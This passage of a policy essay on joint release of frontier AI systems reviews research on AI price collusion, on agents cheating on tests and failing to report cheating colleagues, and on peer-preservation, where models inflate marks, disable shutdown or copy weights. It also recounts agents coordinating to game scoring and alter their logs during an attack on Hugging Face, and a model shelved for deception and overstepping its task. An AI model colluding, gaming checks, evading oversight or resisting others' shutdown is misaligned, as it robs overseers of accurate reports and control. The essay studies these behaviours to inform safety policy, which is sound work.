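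Unlike members of a textbook cartel, the sellers in these markets usually didn't punish price cuts. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, where each made less than half the competitive profit, and they described this in their notes as a stable cooperative outcome. This supports the economists who doubt that high prices always reflect a strategy. But customers pay too much whether or not there is a strategy, and similarly, two AI inspectors that approve everything out of habit are no more useful than two that conspire.

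Another experiment, in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to produce. Each firm could earn more by leaving one product to the other. According to Lee's summary, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs. With no rules, half of the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the models' instructions brought no reliable improvement, but an outside system that detected signs of collusion and imposed penalties cut that share to 5.6%.

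Differences in the sellers' goals or information also affected prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used open-weight models, mainly DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximise long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This premium fell to 10% when one of them had a short-term goal instead, and to 7% when one had less information about its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

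Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But having four sellers may not always be enough to prevent collusion, since Lee's four Claude sellers captured most of the monopoly profit.

A minimum-number rule that counted developers could therefore admit two systems that collude more with each other than with their own copies. A regulator can infer little about which frontier systems would collude most from the combination of cheap models that did so in 2026. But the results suggest that a regulator should test each combination instead of relying on different owners to prevent collusion, and should give the systems different information and conflicting goals, as Drexler proposes.

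### Whether a model reports a cheating colleague

For cross-checking to work, Birch's system has to refuse to conspire with Ash's system and also tell someone if it notices that Ash's system has cheated. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty tested such reporting in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), using seven models from six developers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers put three agents running the same model into a team and gave each a different programming task. One of the five tests for each task contradicted the instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass all five. A fourth team member, whose messages the researchers had written, admitted to cheating, reported that it had handled the same problem honestly, or stayed silent. The researchers ran 420 teams and told half of them that a human auditor would read the team chat.

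Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the colleague's cheating in 90% of its final reports to the user without an auditor and 97% with one, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87% either way. The other five models did so in 0% to 20% of reports. Part of this gap arose because Sol submitted its work as soon as its own program passed the tests, and never opened the team chat after the colleague had posted. The prospect of an auditor made little difference overall, as 31% of agents reported the cheat with one and 29% without.

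The choice of checkers could therefore matter more than their number. If three systems each have an independent 20% chance of reporting a cheat, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If one of the three instead has a 90% chance, that rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.8², or 94%. These rates come from a case in which the colleague openly admitted a minor offence. Reporting could be rarer if the cheat were harder to spot, or if a report had serious consequences for the colleague.

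The colleague's message also changed how often the agents themselves cheated. They cheated 63% of the time with a silent colleague, 66% with a dishonest one and 56% with an honest one. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the most, from 78% with a silent colleague to 98% with a dishonest one and 45% with an honest one. The message made no difference to the Claude models, which never cheated, or to Sol, which always did. Some agents adopted the colleague's excuse and described cheating as the team's normal practice, although their only evidence was a single message.

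Ozer and colleagues also ran 60 teams whose three agents came from different developers. In these teams, 60% of agents cheated with a silent colleague, 72% with a dishonest one and 65% with an honest one. The dishonest colleague had a larger effect than in the same-model teams, and the honest one did not reduce cheating. But the researchers drew the models at random, so some groups contained more models that cheat often. The results don't suggest that mixing developers protects a team from bad influence, but there is too little data to show that it makes things worse.

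### Models that protect other models

A checker may also be less likely to report problems if its report would get another model shut down. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (first published in spring 2026). They asked a model at a fictional AI company to mark another model's work or to manage the files that contained its weights. If the first model did the job properly, the company would shut the second one down. Nobody told the first model to prevent the shutdown. It only read, in company files or its own notes, how well the two had worked together before.

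All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model. They raised its marks above the pass level, disabled the shutdown process or copied its weights to another machine. Some did their job properly only when they believed people were watching. The eight came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so the behaviour was not unique to one developer's training.

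Rates and methods varied widely between models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process for a trusted partner in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a partner's weights in up to 97%. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) describes GPT-5.2 as moderate because it misreported marks and interfered with shutdowns but did not copy weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task openly, which at least lets the operator see that there is a problem, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

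The experiments varied how well the two models had worked together, not whether the same company had built them. They show that models from six developers may protect another AI, but not whether Birch's system would protect Ash's as readily as a copy of itself. Dietrich asserts, without giving data, that the protection is much stronger between models that share an identity. A researcher could test this by giving Birch's system identical work to mark, labelled as Ash's in half the trials and as Birch's own in the rest, and comparing the marks.

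Critics doubt that the results show loyalty. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai said in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) that the models may only be imitating the human writing they learned from, in which people usually protect one another. Other critics suspect that the models recognised an artificial test and played along. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" is a name for what the models did and does not imply a motive. The study itself lists several possible causes, including role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm.

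The wording of the instructions is another possible cause. In March 2026 Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments had schemed to protect themselves largely because their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no language of this kind, so this explanation does not seem to fit her results.

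A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, provides the most useful evidence about motive. It retested five of the models and confirmed that they protected other models, usually more after good cooperation. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad mark. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as the AI. With 50 trials per condition, the test could have missed a small difference, but the result counts against the idea that AIs side with each other against people.

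The models therefore look more like lenient evaluators than conspirators. The protected model also did nothing in return, so this was not collusion in the sense of a deal between two parties. Such leniency would still undermine cross-checking, because an evaluator that won't fail any system gives no warning of a bad one.

The likely cause affects which remedy would work. Dietrich proposes hiding the models' names from the system that judges them, which would help against loyalty to a particular model but less against a general reluctance to cause harm. It might work better to keep the judging system from knowing what will happen to a model that fails, and to let a person decide whether to shut it down.

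### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest real case of AI agents cooperating against their developer's wishes happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents the company was testing attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

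On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the exercises were impossible because of design mistakes, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that other agents were running at the same time and set up an unauthorised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

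One agent coordinated others by handing out hundreds of assignments, which some agents divided up and passed on. The investigators checked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the group. Together the agents did things that none could have done alone, an example of the group abilities that Hammond and colleagues warn about. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, and some looked for ways to alter the records of what they had done.

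METR's findings have some gaps. The data did not capture all the activity, and the records were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, but OpenAI had trained all of them. The incident is therefore strong evidence that copies of a model and closely related models will cooperate, but much weaker evidence that models from rival companies will. A shared origin may have made it easier for the agents to understand and trust one another.

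Cooperation was also easy because the agents were all trying to pass the same kind of test, and none lost anything when another succeeded. In the vending-machine contest, the models were competing for the same sales, and their price agreement soon collapsed. Even when developers compete, their systems' interests may not conflict. If Ash's and Birch's systems both had to get a power plant's software past the same faulty inspection, each could gain by helping the other cheat.

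Agents don't always cooperate when they can. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, the agents also had impossible tasks, and they had a team chat, but only 60 of 1,260 posted in it. Most of those agents could cheat alone in a few steps, whereas the agents in ExploitGym believed cheating would be much harder and they needed help.

The attack in some ways supports using competitors' models as monitors. If a developer monitors its agents with copies of its own model, the copies may share the agents' aims and justifications for misbehaving, which a competitor's model might not. But a developer can already buy access to a competitor's model for this purpose, so it doesn't need a joint release unless its own system is too advanced for any model on sale to understand what it is doing. The developer would also have to choose a monitor that reports what it sees.

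### Newer and more capable models

There is some evidence that collusion increases as models become more capable. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assessed 18 models for seven kinds of risk. Its collusion test involved several agents working together to defraud people. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for collusion, as they did for hacking and manipulation. However, the lab gave collusion no overall risk rating and cautioned that a model's capability alone cannot determine the risk.

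Later results are mixed. Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than older Claude models, while Fable 5 was the only model to start one in its contest. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, larger Qwen models protected their peers less than smaller ones did, though the decline was not steady. Asking models to reason for longer increased this behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. Training seems to affect collusion at least as much as capability does, and AISI concluded the same about cheating.

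If so, a developer may be able to train a model not to collude, but an update could undo that training. A regulator who approved three systems to check one another would have to retest them together whenever any developer changed its model.

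## What a joint release does to the race between developers

A developer that takes more care is less likely to build a misaligned system, but taking care gives its competitors time to get ahead. A joint release might ease the pressure to rush, since a lab that finishes first has to wait anyway. But the policy works best when labs are close in capability, which is also when a lab has the most to lose by being cautious.

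### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of a race between AI developers. Several labs compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

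Each lab values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the lab doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the labs know one another's capabilities, and Ash leads Birch by an amount *Δ*. If Ash chooses safety *s*, Birch can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *Δ* to Birch, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Birch therefore undercuts Ash when

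*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *Δ*/*e*

Ash wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

leader's safety = min(1, *Δ*/*e*)

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and Ash has a lead of 0.2. If Ash chose a safety level of 0.6, Birch could win by going just below 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to Birch and losing only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so Birch would undercut Ash. If Ash chooses 0.4, Birch would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and losing is also worth 0.2, so Birch has nothing to gain. Ash therefore settles at 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of only 0.05, Ash's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, Ash can be completely safe and Birch still gains nothing by undercutting.

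Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each lab's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Labs | No lab knows any capability | Each lab knows only its own | Every lab knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |

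The pattern is more useful than the exact percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure safety or enmity on these scales. When every lab knows all the capabilities, adding labs raises the risk because it shrinks the average gap between the best two, from a third with two labs to a fifth with four. Knowing the capabilities also raises the risk, since a lab that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when a small cut in safety would win the race. A release rule would probably spread this knowledge, because somebody has to announce which labs have qualified.

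### What happens to the prize for coming first

Rivals can balance one another only if they are nearly equal, but in this model, near-equality is dangerous. If two labs are exactly equal, the gap between them is 0 and the winner takes no precautions. Anything that helps laggards catch up, such as making the leader sell access to its models, could therefore produce systems that are more evenly matched but less safe.

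A common release date changes what a lab gains by being ahead, but not the size of the gap. In the original race, Birch gains *e* × *s* by winning instead of Ash. If every lab that meets the date earns the same amount whatever its score, Birch gains nothing by cutting its safety, and both labs can choose full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to another way of shrinking the prize, in which companies promise in advance to share very large profits. Anything that makes losing less painful has the same effect as lowering enmity. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a lead of 0.05 is enough for full safety.

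However, labs that launch on the same day would not normally earn the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this case, but a small extension of their model can illustrate it. Suppose two equally capable labs release together and divide a market. If their scores are equal, each gets half, and a lab whose score is higher by *x* gets an extra *kx* of the market. Suppose also that one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster, which leaves both labs with nothing.

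If both labs are at safety *s* and Birch lowers its own by a small amount *x*, its market share rises from ½ to ½ + *kx*, a proportional gain of 2*kx*. The chance that its system is safe falls from *s* to *s* − *x*, a proportional loss of *x*/*s*. Birch stops cutting when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, so

each lab's safety = min(1, 1/(2*k*))

| Extra market share from scoring 0.1 higher | Each lab's safety |
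|---|---|
| Up to 5 percentage points | 1 |
| 10 points | 0.5 |
| 25 points | 0.2 |
| 50 points | 0.1 |

For equal labs, a joint release is always better than the original race, in which they would take no precautions. The improvement is large if customers care little about small differences in capability, and tiny if the best system takes nearly the whole market.

For unequal labs, releasing on a common date can be worse than racing. In the original model, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, Ash chooses a safety level of 0.4, and only its system comes out. If both labs instead release together in a market where scoring 0.1 higher is worth 25 points, Ash chooses about 0.27 and Birch about 0.13. Both systems then reach the public, and the chance that both are safe is under 4%.

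The real market probably lies between these extremes. All the leading companies kept selling their models while first place in the rankings changed hands in the autumn of 2026, so the top-ranked company does not take the whole market. But a lab may want to be ahead for reasons other than sales. A small advantage on the release date could matter a great deal if the more capable system can defeat the other in a cyberattack or design a much better successor.

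In the illustration, the labs may take less care if rival systems can contain a bad one. Suppose that scoring 0.1 higher is worth 5 points of the market. If one unsafe system is enough for a disaster, both labs choose full safety. If a safe system can contain an unsafe one, a disaster happens only if both fail, so each lab relies partly on the other's care. Both then lower their safety to about 0.38, and the chance that both fail is 0.62², or 38%. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will limit the damage. The usual probability argument for having several systems assumes that each lab's risk stays the same however many others there are. That assumption may be too optimistic if labs expect their rivals to catch their mistakes.

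### Models in which labs can wait or respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each lab chooses its level of safety once, and the winner takes everything. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of them give different results about information and waiting.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) studied races in which a small advantage makes victory more likely without guaranteeing it. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small advantages are more decisive, which fits the market-share illustration. They also found that learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because labs can relax if they discover they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners if they discover they are close. By that reasoning, the leading companies increase the risk when they publish scores that show they are close.

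Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race in which waiting allows further learning before anyone uses a risky technology. Each lab has to weigh what it could learn by waiting against the chance that a rival will go first. With a common release date, a lab no longer has to worry about a rival going first, provided the labs trust one another to keep to the date.

Without that trust, labs may not wait even when the danger is enormous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which labs deploy early because they fear coming second, however large the possible disaster. If Ash expects Birch to deploy an unsafe system anyway, it also expects to suffer the disaster whether or not it waits. The disaster then hardly affects its decision, but the advantage of going first still does. A credible joint release would change what Ash expects Birch to do.

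The distance to the finish also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues model a race that takes a set number of rounds of work. Careful labs take precautions in every round and move more slowly, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback that, in the basic model, harms only them. When the finish is near, labs that ignore safety win, and society is worse off. When it is far off, enforcing caution sometimes does more harm than good, because society would benefit from faster progress. A fixed release date gives every lab a finish line, which may be very near for a lab that is behind schedule.

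The clearest disagreement is about whether labs should see what their competitors are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain limit, because a company that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, both may continue forever, and disaster becomes certain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the labs in their model could not respond to what they learned. Under a release rule, publishing a ranking of capabilities could therefore do harm, while promptly reporting what each lab is doing could help.

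In this model, each company would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Faster reporting means it loses less by waiting. When the companies trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely at first. Monitoring restores the early stop only once detection is fast enough.

A later model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets two companies speed up and slow down as they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, as a fraction of the companies' top speed. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*. The result depends on the danger of racing, which they express as a constant rate of disaster:

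- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain pacing, and both race.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can sustain itself and constant racing cannot.

With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Profit-seeking companies can therefore restrain themselves without a law, but only if they believe the danger to their own business is large. Many people would consider a technology too dangerous well before its developers had a financial reason to slow down.

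Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company keeps a new model hidden for some time before deploying it. A company that secretly races while its rival keeps to the pace of safety research gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the hidden period. With *g* = 0.5 and six months of secrecy, the lead equals three months of progress at full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, the companies stop keeping to the pace of safety research if the hidden period is too long. With the paper's example values and a constant disaster rate, the hidden period can be about seven times as long before this happens at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

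This is a problem for anyone who wants both pacing and joint release. A release rule keeps finished models off the market, so competitors must wait longer to see what a lab has. Ash's system would be public in March without the rule and in June with it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside inspector with ongoing access like an employee's. A joint release would need something similar to avoid making secret racing more attractive.

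### What a common date would encourage

Under a common-date rule, the lab with the most reason to hurry is the one that might narrowly miss the date. Suppose a lab has six months of careful work left and the date is five months away. If skipping safety work lets it move one and a half times as fast, it can finish in four months. If it misses the date, it will release its model after competitors have signed up the customers who were waiting for a new one.

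How much Cedar loses by missing a joint date depends on when it may release next. If it has to wait for the next joint date and the dates are a year apart, missing one by a month costs it a year of sales. If the dates come every month, Cedar loses very little and can finish its tests. Frequent dates therefore reduce the pressure to rush, but they also make the policy more like ordinary competition, since Ash would wait at most a month for anyone else.

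Ash and Birch finish early and could spend the remaining time looking for faults, but if customers choose the most capable system on release day, they may gain more from further training. The rule could require every lab to submit a final version two months before the release and then change it only to fix faults. This would protect the last two months for testing, though labs would still race to make the submitted version as capable as possible.

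### What a minimum number would encourage

If the rule requires three systems, Ash and Birch cannot bring the release forward by hurrying. In the original example, Cedar finishes third, six months before Dogwood, so it has plenty of time to be careful. If Dogwood were only two weeks behind, Cedar and Dogwood would race each other for third place, as Ash and Birch would otherwise have raced for first, and whichever took fewer precautions could join the launch.

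Cedar could also gain by being slow, because stronger competitors can't sell their new systems until Cedar is ready. Cedar might demand money or computing power from them to finish sooner. If Ash and Birch would each earn $500 million a month from their new systems, every month that Cedar saves is worth up to $1 billion to them together. Each would prefer the other to pay, so it might be that neither does.

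Helping a lagging developer could improve safety if the help were better tests or more computing power to run them. Sharing models or training data would be more doubtful, since it could give both systems the same faults. Ash would also have little reason to turn Cedar into a strong competitor. Its easiest option would be to help the weakest lab that could count towards the minimum, and only until that lab reached the threshold. A system too weak to hold Ash's in check would then satisfy the rule.

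In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader sometimes chooses to wait for its rival to catch up, depending on what it expects the rival to do next. In one example, the leader expects the rival to keep racing after catching up, and waiting leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing immediately would. A minimum-number rule forces Ash to wait without assuring it that Birch and Cedar will show restraint afterwards.

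### What cross-checking and delayed sales would encourage

When labs check each other's systems before a joint release, each gains influence over its competitors' products. Suppose Birch checks Ash's system. If a bad report delays only Ash's system, Birch may exaggerate the faults it finds. If a bad report delays the whole release, Birch has a reason to overlook faults, because its own system would be delayed too. Exaggeration is probably easier to correct, since Ash can ask independent engineers to examine a fault that Birch reports, but nobody may look for one that Birch leaves out.

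Every form of the rule makes it more attractive to use a finished system internally. Ash can't sell its system until June, so the chips that would have served customers are available for research. Ash could also avoid the rule by selling a version just below the capability threshold and using the stronger version for its own work. A lab that expected other labs to do this would be unwise to treat their release dates as evidence that nobody was racing.

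### Safety policies that respond to competitors

The leading labs' policies partly account for this rivalry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and assess whether the adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

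*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. The clause makes OpenAI's standard depend on the least careful competitor, but it allows the company to move only towards that competitor's standard, not below it. A race to the bottom requires labs to undercut each other. If two labs both followed the clause, neither could lower the other's standard, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. The danger comes from a third lab with no such limit, whose careless release could loosen everyone's requirements.

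The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to urge the US government to regulate. In February 2026, *Time* magazine reported that a new version of the policy had dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

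If everyone kept to an agreed release date, OpenAI's clause would rarely matter before then, because it applies after a competitor has released something. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply while a competitor's model was still in development, which a release date would not prevent. OpenAI's clause may also change, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

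Some evidence suggests that competition has already shortened safety testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models, whereas one tester of GPT-4 had six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions these reports of much shorter reviews. OpenAI attributed part of the change to more efficient, automated tests. Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but some dangerous abilities take testers a long time to find. The change is also what one would expect from the race model.

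### Slowing down without an agreement

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is harder to reconcile with the race model. In August it paused some work on what became GPT-6 Astra, possibly the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It also stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run and had not said when the run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

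Anthropic did not follow, having said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was therefore slowing down alone while its closest competitor continued, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin adds that pressure from investors works against safety, and AI shares fell that September after company leaders called for pacing.

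The slowdown had some drawbacks for OpenAI, but it did not cause a long delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% in computing power. If all of a lab's work carried that overhead, a ten-month project would take twelve months on the same chips. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after Axios reported the pause. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber activity and calls Astra the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

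On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

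*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI was also level with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index, and the formula for the leader's safety would predict almost no caution in that position.

One explanation is that carelessness harms a lab more than the model assumes. The model's only penalty is a disaster that hurts everybody equally. But an AI that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and its maker would get most of the blame for an accident. This mattered especially to OpenAI after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by being cautious that autumn, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models within the previous month. The replacement, GPT-6.2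 Astra, followed in November.

The decision is good evidence that a lab can hold back a strong model in a close race without an agreement, but weaker evidence of what the same lab would do if waiting meant falling permanently behind. A company that withholds a product may also still be using it internally, although Jain said internal development had to be safe too, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists separate safeguards for research and internal deployment.

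A joint release rule might have made it harder for OpenAI to decide to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose the three leading labs had agreed to release on 15 October and again in January. OpenAI would have given up three months of sales by withdrawing the model, instead of about one, so its managers would have had more reason to decide that the faults were tolerable. Under a rule that required all three labs to be ready, Anthropic and Google would also have had to wait for the replacement, giving them a commercial reason to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious.

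## Whether developers can agree on a release date

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra without asking anyone. A joint release is harder to arrange, because Ash has to give up months of sales in return for promises from its competitors. Such an agreement needs few enough parties to agree on terms, a shared measure of when their systems are comparable, a way to check that measure, and a penalty for releasing early.

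There is no public sign that the leading labs have ever tried to agree on a release date. But they spent the second half of 2026 discussing whether to slow down together, so most of the evidence on whether they can coordinate comes from that discussion.

### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, now at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. Common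 knowledge could matter even without a formal agreement, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, when the danger is within a certain range, companies either race or hold back depending on what they expect of each other.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits for companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to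 the first, which it could do alone.

Anthropic's main rivals endorsed Dario Amodei's essay the day he published it. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay came out at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

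Those details included how much to slow down, when to start and what would count as breaking the agreement. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, the effort was either a bid for regulation that would favour the two companies or an election stunt. Sacks and others also objected that slowing down would let China catch up. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that President Trump pushed back too.

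The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise it whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic was ahead in the market and preparing to go public. Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't write its own rules.

The labs did some of what Sacks dared them to do. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and said the competitive disadvantage was real (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In late November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). But each company acted alone and chose its own terms, and by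 18 November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had stronger models out than in September. The labs had promised under a White House accord to develop common safety standards, but in early December they were still arguing about what to measure.

### Slowing together and releasing together

Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading developer can accept that more easily than a joint release, in which it would lose the period when it alone has the best product to sell. The September endorsements therefore should not be read as support for a joint release.

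OpenAI has published arguments for both cooperation and competition between developers. In its statement of principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president Greg Brockman say that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. Preventing such a concentration is also the main aim of a joint release, but Altman and Brockman were describing ordinary competition, in which developers do not wait for each other before releasing their systems.

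Their actual proposal could, as a side effect, bring the labs closer together in capability. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Suppose Ash reaches the first limit in March and Cedar reaches it in June, but nobody can demonstrate the safeguards until July. Ash has to stop improving its system for four months, and by then Cedar has caught up. A limit on how fast labs improve their systems would not have this effect. But Ash could still sell its system from March, so the capability limit would not make the labs release at the same time.

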